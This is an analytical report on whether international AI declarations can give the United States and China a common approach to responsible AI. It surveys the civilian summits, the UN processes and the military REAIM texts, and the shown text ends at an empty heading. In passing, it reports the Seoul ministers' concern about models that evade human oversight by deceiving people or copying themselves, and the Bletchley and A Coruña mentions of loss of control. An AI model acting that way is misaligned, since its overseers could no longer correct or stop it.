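# Can international AI declarations produce a common approach to responsible AI while the United States and China are rivals?

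## What is an AI declaration, and what would a common approach be?

An AI declaration is a public text in which states set out shared aims or principles for artificial intelligence (AI) without taking on a legal duty. Governments have issued several since 2023, some on civilian AI and some on AI in war. Many use the term "responsible AI" to mean AI that people build and use lawfully, safely and with someone accountable for the results. The United States and China, home to nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, have each endorsed some declarations and refused others, but they have seldom endorsed the same one. In 2026 they also opened a bilateral dialogue on AI risks. Much of the hope for this diplomacy rests on the idea that both governments fear loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

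### Declarations, resolutions and treaties

A treaty binds the states that join it. They negotiate it, sign it and, in most cases, ratify it, which means that each state confirms its consent under its own constitution. The Department of Justice Canada counts agreements as treaties whatever their title, including conventions, covenants and protocols, provided that states concluded them in writing under international law. The United States uses "treaty" more narrowly, for an agreement that two thirds of the Senate have approved and the President has ratified (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Other binding international agreements are called executive agreements there.

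When a state breaks a treaty, the other parties may suspend or end it, take countermeasures within the limits of international law, or go to court if a court has jurisdiction. The law also restricts how a state may leave a treaty.

An AI declaration is a non-binding text that a conference or an international body drafts and approves. A government joins by announcing its endorsement and does not have to ratify anything. It can leave by announcing its withdrawal or simply by ignoring the text. Courts cannot enforce a non-binding text, and there is no legal remedy for a breach, as Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway point out in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), a study of more than three thousand such texts that the United States has concluded. A breach can still damage a government's reputation and lose it the goodwill of its partners. The US State Department tells diplomats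 in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that these texts may carry "significant moral or political weight".

A resolution of the United Nations General Assembly, in which all 193 member states sit, has nearly the same legal force as a declaration. The Assembly can only recommend; among UN bodies, only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions. States join a declaration individually, whereas the Assembly adopts a resolution as a body, either by a vote or by consensus, which means only that no member asked for a vote. Roughly 80% of resolutions are adopted by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, and a government that lets a resolution pass this way may explain its reservations to the Assembly. Saying that the United States and China joined a consensus is therefore a weaker claim than saying that they endorsed a declaration, because a state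 can join a consensus by staying silent. The Institute of International Law (1987), a society of jurists, concluded that the Assembly's recommendations can still contribute to the development of international law, even though the Assembly cannot enact it.

When it is unclear whether a text is legally binding, lawyers ask what the states that made it intended. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is drafting guidance on this. In June, Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented its drafting committee's definition of such an agreement as a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A clause stating that the text is not binding normally settles the matter. Without one, lawyers weigh several factors together, including the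 circumstances in which states adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. The definition includes "as such" because a non-binding text can still have indirect legal effects. Some members of the committee noted that it may count as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. This could matter for AI in war, where treaties on the conduct of hostilities already apply.

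American drafters use "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" only in binding texts. The United States asked the Commission to drop the phrase "non-legally binding international agreements" from its project, arguing that "agreement" is one of the few words that distinguish binding texts from non-binding ones. A Federal Trade Commission official told Bradley and colleagues that the State Department's review of a draft may amount to an email asking the agency to change "shall" to "intend to".

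### Why governments choose texts that do not bind

Non-binding declarations are attractive mostly for practical reasons. An American President can conclude one on almost any topic without asking Congress, so agreement can come as quickly as diplomats can negotiate it. Treaties, by contrast, have become very hard to pass. Bradley and colleagues report that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and the Obama administration about five, while the first Trump administration sent five in its first three and a half years. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". China does not face this obstacle, because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties under the leadership of the Communist Party. But Beijing still has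 to consider it when judging how far it can rely on an American promise.

Governments can also leave such agreements easily. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 without needing anyone's consent.

Secrecy used to be another advantage of non-binding texts. Until September 2023, American law did not require the government to publish them or report them to Congress. Bradley and colleagues had to send freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty agencies to find the unpublished ones. The government must now send Congress any that could significantly affect foreign policy and, with some exceptions, publish them. Secrecy explains little about why governments issue declarations, which are meant to be seen, but it can matter a good deal when two rivals want a quiet understanding.

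Governments also prefer non-binding texts when a subject is still changing, when they doubt they can do what they promise, or when they do not yet trust the other side. An official in the antitrust division of the US Justice Department called such texts "trust-building exercises" and said his office tended to use them with China, India and Russia. A binding agreement might come later, once the relationship had developed.

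A non-binding declaration is less credible than a treaty. A treaty that has passed through open debate in a legislature gives foreign partners evidence of how broad its support is, and a minister's word gives them much less. A State Department lawyer told Bradley and colleagues that the United States chose binding agreements when "they wanted the country to pay attention to the agreement". The difference is limited, though, because few treaties can be enforced by a court, and states keep both kinds of promise largely out of self-interest, reciprocity and concern for their reputation. Credibility also matters less when states' interests converge and they only need to coordinate, so a non-binding text may then work as well as a treaty. It probably won't if each side would gain by breaking a promise that the other keeps. Much of the disagreement about AI diplomacy between the United States and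 China is over which of these situations the two countries are in.

### Three degrees of a common approach

A "common approach" to responsible AI can mean any of three degrees of agreement. Countries could endorse the same words, such as "a human decides on the use of force", carry out the same minimum commitments nationally, or follow the same rules with checks.

If the two governments agree only on the words, both endorse the sentence but each keeps its own interpretation. One army might hold that a human has decided when an officer launches a weapon in the morning and leaves it to pick targets until evening, while the other might require a person to approve every strike. Neither has broken its word, because the text doesn't define "decides". Such an agreement commits them to little, but allies, legislators and a country's own officers can quote the sentence back at the government that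 endorsed it.

If the two governments adopt the same minimum commitments, they also agree on the least each must do. They might promise that no weapon fires without an order from a named officer who knows the target and can call off the attack. Washington would write this into a Defense Department directive and Beijing into the regulations of its Central Military Commission, each in its own legal language. Either could go further. Each would judge its own compliance, and the other would know only what it could read in published rules or learn by spying.

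The same rules with checks would require both armies to share one definition of "decides". They would also require verification, which means each state can check that the other keeps its promise. Inspectors might examine records of who approved which strike, for instance, or test a weapon's software to see whether it can fire without an order. Both sides would find this much harder to accept, because the evidence is inside weapons that neither wants a rival to examine.

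The degree of agreement is separate from the legal form of the text. The Iran deal was an unsigned political commitment, yet international inspectors monitored Iran's compliance, so a declaration could in principle include checks too. A treaty, meanwhile, could contain little more than agreed words. The Paris Agreement on climate change is a treaty, but its drafters wrote "should" instead of "shall" in the clause on American emission cuts so that the cuts would not be a legal duty.

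Whether the United States and China can reach a common approach, or already have, depends on how much agreement the term requires. Texts that both have endorsed are good evidence that they accept the same wording, weak evidence that they accept the same minimum standards, and no evidence that either would let the other check its compliance.

### The rivalry in late 2026

American companies make the best AI models, and most estimates put Chinese companies months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In its data, which run to about the start of 2026, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months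 behind.

The race looks almost even on other measures. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. Both these percentages and estimates of a lag in months can be right. A percentage compares scores at one moment, while a lag is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's earlier level, and when models improve quickly, a small difference in score may take a while to close. Rankings are also unstable. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that even in July it was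 well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software. China's strength may lie in how many developers it has. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American champions with dozens of strong Chinese developers.

The American advantage is clearer in chips. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and US-led restrictions also keep China from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines. A November 2026 rule extends these export controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the controls are meant to stop uses of American technology that threaten national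 security while allowing its lawful sale abroad ("super intelligence" has been the Trump administration's name for AI since September). ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes the aim more bluntly as keeping an edge over China. China's leaders have responded by calling for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. How far the controls hold China back is uncertain, but Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, counts them among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

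The American and Chinese governments treat AI as both economic and military power because the same models and chips serve both purposes. A model that writes commercial software can also search an enemy's software for flaws. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that makes such flaws easier to find and "weaponize". The economic stakes became clear in early 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Washington accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", the training of models to imitate American ones. Each government therefore has grounds to suspect that limiting its own AI would give the other a commercial or military advantage.

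### Civilian and military declarations

Governments mostly deal with civilian and military AI in separate texts, and many of the civilian texts exclude defence. Two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and one by China, apply only to the "non-military domain". Military AI is discussed at separate meetings, mainly the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Because of this separation, countries whose armies plan against each other can still agree on AI in hospitals or schools.

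The separation of civilian and military declarations makes the record of endorsements easy to misread. A government can endorse a civilian declaration on safe AI and refuse a military one in the same year without contradicting itself. A text that excludes defence would not include a sentence such as "a human decides on the use of force". Yet an army can use the same frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) that a company sells to banks and hospitals. If the only promise to keep that model under control is in a civilian declaration, it may not cover the army's copy.

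## Which civilian AI declarations have both powers joined?

The United States and China have both endorsed two declarations from the main series of AI summits, those of Bletchley Park in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026. At the summits in between, the United States but not China endorsed the Seoul texts of 2024, and China but not the United States endorsed the Paris statement of 2025. Both countries have also joined the consensus on two General Assembly resolutions and on one ministerial statement of the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of major economies.

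| Declaration | Endorsers | United States | China | What the endorsers undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | To study the risks of frontier models together and make safety policy at home |
| Seoul (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To cooperate on safety research |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | To work out when a model's risks become severe |
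| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | To widen access to AI and start a UN panel and dialogue |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | To "take note" of voluntary projects for sharing and adopting AI |

### From catastrophic risk to adoption

The British government hosted the first summit, which focused mainly on frontier models. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That last phrase is the closest any summit declaration endorsed by both powers has come to naming loss of control. The governments worried most about cybersecurity and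 biotechnology.

The governments' commitments were modest compared with this diagnosis. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier models, and to support an international network of safety research. Each country would make its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The governments said that companies building frontier models had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities. They did not set a deadline or say how dangerous a model would have to be before a government should step in.

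South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit, in Seoul, six months later. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the summit's three texts and lists their endorsers. Leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union agreed on a declaration and an annex on safety science. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a separate statement the next day.

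The ministers' statement is the most concrete of the summit texts. It describes two ways a model could pose a severe risk. The model might give real help to terrorists or other non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might be able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to find the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. The frameworks they had in mind were for "commercially or publicly available" models, so they would not cover a model built only for an army.

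China endorsed none of the Seoul texts, which give no reason for its absence. Beijing would have found the leaders' pledge to "protect and promote democratic values" awkward, but the ministers' statement does not include that phrase. Human rights are also an unlikely obstacle, since China endorsed references to them at Bletchley and again in Paris. Although the ministers' statement was more demanding than the Bletchley declaration, 25 of the 28 countries at Bletchley endorsed it, and Mexico and New Zealand joined them. The three that dropped out were Brazil, Ireland and China, the country whose participation mattered most after America's.

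Donald Trump was back in the White House by the Paris summit in February 2025, and France, which co-hosted with India, had dropped "safety" from the event's name and called it the AI Action Summit. The statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) gives priority to narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, improving working life and "making AI sustainable for people and the planet". Its endorsers welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and founding members launched a platform to fund and share public-interest AI projects. In a short paragraph on safety near the end, the endorsers commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to address are those to "information integrity". The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to bring to Paris.

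The Canadian list has 60 endorsers, including China. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later total of 64. The United States and Britain did not join. Reuters reported that Washington did not immediately explain why, so the best evidence of its reasons is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit.

Vance told the other delegations that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection as a burden on American companies, especially small ones. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public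 or the company. He said America would build the most powerful systems itself, with chips of its own design.

He then warned that working with "authoritarian regimes" that sell cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He did not name China in that passage, but the reference was clear.

Vance's speech did not object to particular clauses of the Paris statement, which contains no regulation. He said that America wanted international regulatory regimes, provided that they encouraged AI. But a statement about inclusion, sustainability and "coordination in international governance", with China among its endorsers, fitted poorly with almost everything in the speech. The American government seems to have disliked the statement's aims. Britain found that it didn't go far enough. A spokesperson told reporters that the text offered too little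 that was practical on global governance, and another said that Britain would only join initiatives in its national interest.

The United States and China both endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit a year later. The summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States endorsed the declaration even though Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led its delegation, seemed to rule out any common text when he said on the last day, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

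The declaration's wording made it easy to join, because a government could endorse every line without having to take any immediate action. In *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the endorsers "take note of" six initiatives, including a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions. The document is only a few pages long but uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "governance".

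Reports differ on how many governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration because some joined late. The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later, bringing the total to the 91 reported in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

### Did wider support cost stronger wording?

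The summits' language on risk weakened between Bletchley and New Delhi. At Bletchley the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The second sentence looks like an edited version of the first, with "risks" changed to "security aspects", "especially urgent" changed to "important", and the reference to addressing the risks removed.

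The main verbs also weakened. Governments at Bletchley "resolve" to cooperate. The Seoul ministers "plan" to identify thresholds, which is a weaker verb for a much more definite task, and they hoped to have results by a set date. The Paris endorsers "will keep addressing" the risks to information integrity, which commits them to continue what they were already doing, and the New Delhi endorsers mostly take note.

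Over the same period the number of endorsers, counting organisations as well as countries, roughly tripled from 29 to 91. The hosts probably gained some of this support by weakening the wording, but the totals also depend on who attended. The British list is simply a list of the countries represented at Bletchley, whereas the Paris summit drew participants from more than 100 countries, many of which did not endorse the statement. The organisers in New Delhi also wanted a text for countries that mainly import AI. A minister from such a country may care more about affordable computing than about a model that copies itself, and would not think the change of subject weakened the text.

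The trade-off between strong wording and broad support is a poor explanation of which declarations the United States and China joined. Both accepted wording about catastrophic harm in 2023. The Paris statement was much weaker on safety than the Seoul ministers' text, yet the United States did not join it.

Two other changes fit the record better. Between Seoul and Paris, an American government that promoted safety institutes was replaced by one that saw talk of safety as a threat to its industry. Between Paris and New Delhi, the drafters dropped themes that the new administration disliked. The Paris statement mentions gender equality, market concentration and international governance, and the New Delhi declaration mentions none of them. The Paris statement had already left out catastrophic risk. That left both powers to endorse a shared wish to see AI spread, on which they had never really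 disagreed.

The New Delhi declaration is therefore weaker evidence of a common approach to responsible AI than its long list of endorsers would suggest. The United States and China both endorsed it, but the text they agreed on concerns access and adoption. The Bletchley declaration is better evidence because in it they agreed on what could go wrong. However, it is three years old, and a different American administration endorsed it.

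### The United Nations track

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on AI and sustainable development, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. Four months later it adopted a Chinese one on international cooperation in building AI capacity, meaning the skills, infrastructure and institutions that poorer countries need to use AI. It adopted both without a vote. The leaders in Seoul said the American resolution had "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards".

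Joining a consensus is weaker evidence of agreement than endorsing a text, but neither power blocked or contested the other's draft. In 2024 the two drafts looked like halves of one programme, with the United States addressing safeguards and China addressing capacity. China has kept to its half, while the United States has since moved away from its own.

The UN's two standing projects on civilian AI grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess evidence but do not make rules. They wrote their first report, on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, in three months and presented it in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

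The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups, launched by the UN on 25 September 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists its subjects as safe development, gaps in capacity, the socioeconomic effects of AI and how well national rules fit together. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said no earlier forum on AI had given every country "a seat at the table", according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including more than 60 ministers.

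The session ended with a summary by the co-chairs rather than a declaration for governments to endorse. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) describes the recurring themes as AI divides, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. Xinhua's report that the Dialogue "called for" a global governance system makes the meeting sound more united than the summary does. Because a chairs' summary records what people said without any state endorsing the text, it is weaker evidence of agreement than even the General Assembly resolutions.

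China used the session to argue that the UN should be the "main channel" of AI governance. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke mostly about building capacity. He also defined digital sovereignty as countries' right to choose their AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". That was presumably aimed at Washington, which had spent the previous year urging other countries to buy American.

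The United States opposed the project at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's launch. In another statement at the UN in 2025, the US government called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". Kratsios repeated the message in New Delhi, and Trump later did so in Shenzhen.

Both governments use the word "sovereignty" with approval, but they draw different conclusions from it. For Jia, it means freedom from pressure to choose a side. New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reported that Kratsios spoke in New Delhi of "real AI sovereignty", which a country would gain by building its own systems on American technology. Both governments could endorse a declaration that promised to respect sovereignty in AI, but they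 would still disagree about what it allowed.

The two powers disagree over the UN partly because of venue. China wants a forum where every state has a seat and where it can expect support from developing countries. The United States objects to control by any global body, but in the same statement it offered to "engage with countries to foster innovation". That position allows bilateral deals and loose texts such as New Delhi's, but it makes a UN agreement that both powers would treat as their main commitment unlikely, at least under this administration.

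### Rival offers to other countries

While the two governments argued in Geneva about who should govern AI, they were also competing to supply it. China's most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai that the United States has not joined. Chinese leaders proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva session ended. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

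Unlike the summit declarations, the WAICO agreement is a treaty, which makes it the firmest legal commitment on civilian AI that either power has sponsored. But it commits its members only to an organisation. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives the organisation's purpose as ensuring that AI is beneficial, safe and fair, which is no more specific than the Paris statement. Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to "the call of the Global South". Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. His presence gave the organisation some of the UN's standing, though it is not part of the UN.

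Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that by November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described the organisation as still preparing to become fully operational, with a focus on practical partnerships and on capacity in the Global South. Until WAICO spends money or trains people, the size of its membership mainly reflects diplomatic goodwill towards China.

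The United States is offering other countries AI products. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a programme to export American AI. He directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to put together "full-stack" packages, each combining chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, which the government could help finance and promote abroad. In Paris, Vance had already described America as the "partner of choice" for foreign countries, and Kratsios made much the same pitch in New Delhi. The programme works alongside the export controls. The United States tries to keep its best chips from China while encouraging almost everyone else to depend on them.

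China has products to offer too. Many of its best models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Capelouto (2026) writes in *Token diplomacy* that Kimi K3 and other Chinese open-weight models set off a bitter dispute in the American AI industry soon after the Geneva meetings. A government with little money may prefer a free model it can run on its own machines to a seat in Shanghai or an American package.

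In September 2026 the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that backed pro-innovation policy and workforce development. As in the New Delhi text from the same year, both powers supported the spread of AI and neither had to give anything up. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the G20 statement as the beginning of an American answer to WAICO, but the fact that China joined it weakens that reading.

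Other countries have not had to choose between these texts. Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Choosing equipment is harder to undo, because a ministry that builds its services on one country's chips and models will tend to adopt that country's security tests and technical standards too, and replacing them later takes time and money. If the export contest lasts long enough, governments could endorse the same declarations while running their AI under two sets of working rules.

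## Why did both powers stay out of the latest military AI declaration?

The main declarations on military AI come from the REAIM summits. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action from The Hague in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024, and neither endorsed the Pathways to Action from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither government appears to have explained why. China had already stayed out in 2024, so only the American refusal was new in 2026, and the two refusals may be largely unrelated.

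| Declaration | Endorsers | United States | China | What the endorsers undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 states | Yes | Yes | To work to keep people responsible for military decisions that involve AI |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | More than 60 states | Yes | No | To keep people suitably involved, above all in decisions on nuclear weapons |
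| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | 35 states at the close, 45 later | No | No | To test, document and review military AI at home, and to share some information |

### The Hague and Seoul

Governments gave up very little by endorsing the Call to Action. In the text REAIM (2023) published, they promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using military AI. They also invite states to write national strategies, but don't specify what those should contain. In most of the 25 points, they recognise a risk, an opportunity or somebody's earlier work. In one, they accept both that an army could fall behind by adopting AI too slowly and that it could do inadvertent harm by adopting it too early, so the point could be used to argue for either faster or slower adoption.

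The summit drew 2,000 people from 100 countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023). Counts of the endorsing countries vary. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023), the Dutch foreign minister announced more than 60. *Responsible by Design* (2025), by GC REAIM, a global commission of experts that the Dutch government launched at the summit, gives 58. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, gives more than 50 and confirms that both powers were among them.

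The United States also issued its own text in 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and invited other states to endorse it. *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, lists it among the texts that bear on AI and nuclear weapons, an area where governments have concentrated on keeping a "human in the loop". Allies can join such a declaration more easily than a rival can. Chinese diplomats can at least argue over the draft at a summit, but China would have to endorse a statement of American policy to join the Political Declaration.

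The Seoul summit drew government representatives from 96 countries, including China. A Reuters report in Dawn, *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024), described the summit's text as more practical than the one from The Hague. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), and the Global Commission later counted 63. China was not one of them, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported on the day.

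China's reasons are unclear, but the Blueprint's wording offers some clues. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the full text of the Blueprint, affirms the importance of "human control and involvement for all actions" critical to informing and executing decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had used almost the same words in a joint 2022 paper, so China would have been endorsing a formula that three other nuclear powers had written without it. Beijing can't have objected to the basic principle, because two months later Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Blueprint's wording is broader, since actions that "inform" such a decision could include the work of early-warning and intelligence systems.

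Another paragraph calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors". China, which cannot buy America's best chips, might well read this as a defence of export controls, even though the same paragraph protects access to AI for non-military uses. The Blueprint also acknowledges the American Political Declaration, alongside several other initiatives on military AI. Any of these passages could have put Beijing off, but that is a guess based on the text.

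### What endorsing the 2026 text would involve

REAIM's Pathways to Action, drafted in A Coruña, aims to turn the earlier principles into working practice. It invites states to assess the risks of a military AI system before using it and to test it for the particular job it will do. States should have their lawyers review AI-enabled weapons. Armies should train operators, keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct what happened, and have a way to report incidents. They should also have clear chains of command, so that an individual answers for each operation. The text suggests that each government appoint an official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate these measures. AI systems that advise commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement".

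The text proposes voluntary confidence-building measures between states, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Governments could share their policies and legal review methods, hold joint exercises, visit one another's research centres and consider arrangements for talking in a crisis.

The endorsers also list "loss of control" among the risks of military AI. No summit declaration that both powers have endorsed lists this risk in those words. The endorsers warn that rapid advances, possibly including artificial superintelligence, could outpace the methods for testing such systems.

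Of the three REAIM texts, the Pathways to Action comes closest to a common approach, meaning minimum commitments that each country carries out nationally, but it still falls some way short. States are to share information "where consistent with national security", "consider" risk assessments and certify systems "where appropriate". A defence ministry that already tests its weapons and trains its operators could endorse the text and change very little, because it does not specify how much testing is enough.

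The Global Commission had wanted more. Its report, published five months before the summit, made five core recommendations. According to RSIS, the Pathways to Action reflects two of them, which are to base military AI on ethical principles and international law, and to adopt national policies that keep people responsible from a system's design to its retirement. The summit left out the other three:

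- a legally binding agreement that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons
- a permanent international dialogue on military AI, open to companies and civil society as well as states
- a central network of experts to help countries that lack the knowledge to manage military AI.

The endorsers only "take note" of the commission's report, but HCSS, the commission's secretariat, presents the mention as a direct contribution to policy in *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026).

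GC REAIM's nuclear recommendation called for agreement "at a legally binding level" but accepted national policy declarations as a way to get there. The Pathways to Action does not mention nuclear weapons, omitting even the non-binding sentence from Seoul. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. The United States and China did not endorse the text even without a nuclear clause. France, Britain and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons, did endorse it, but might not have if it had included a binding nuclear clause.

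RSIS suggests that governments were wary of paying for new institutions such as the dialogue and the network. The summit ended with no host named for a fourth meeting.

### What the two governments have said

Washington seems to have given no public explanation. China's foreign ministry did not explain the refusal in its published account of China's position at the summit, which Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reproduces in English. Li Chijiang, the arms control official who led the Chinese delegation, told the summit that weapons must always stay "under human control". He urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and said China would keep bringing AI into its armed forces without joining an arms race.

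Nearly everything Li said is compatible with the text he did not endorse. The most likely conflict is with his call for the United Nations to play "its due role" and for rules that rest on "broad consensus". A summit series run by the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain does not meet those demands. China made the same argument about civilian AI in Geneva five months later. But it endorsed the summit series' 2023 text, so its preference for the UN can only be part of the explanation.

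Other accounts of the motives are inference. The fullest comes from Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, a newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. He argues that the United States wants to protect its lead in military AI and does not want to write rules with China. China, in his view, found the principles vague and feared that they would lock in Western dominance while it was still catching up. He adds two obstacles for both countries: each would struggle to check the other's compliance, and the technology changes faster than diplomats can write rules.

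Jin's account of China's thinking deserves some attention because of where he published it, but it is not an official statement. His account of the American refusal is weaker, because he describes it as a refusal to accept binding rules and the Pathways to Action is not binding. He also says both governments worried that the text would constrain them and dismissed it as too vague to be worth signing. A government could hold both views about different paragraphs, but Jin does not say which ones.

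Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, gave a simpler explanation in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), another Reuters report. She said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, but did not say whether she meant the United States or China. Her explanation fits the sequence of REAIM texts, each of which was more specific than the one before and had less support from the two powers.

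The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would like everyone to show restraint but fears being the only one that does. This applies to some of the recommendations in Pathways to Action more than others. An army that opens a research centre to foreign visitors may give away information and get nothing in return. But testing targeting software makes it more reliable, whatever rivals do. Testing takes time, which matters to a government that thinks it is in a race, but most of the recommendations would be in an army's own interest even if no other country followed them.

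### How much did the rivalry matter?

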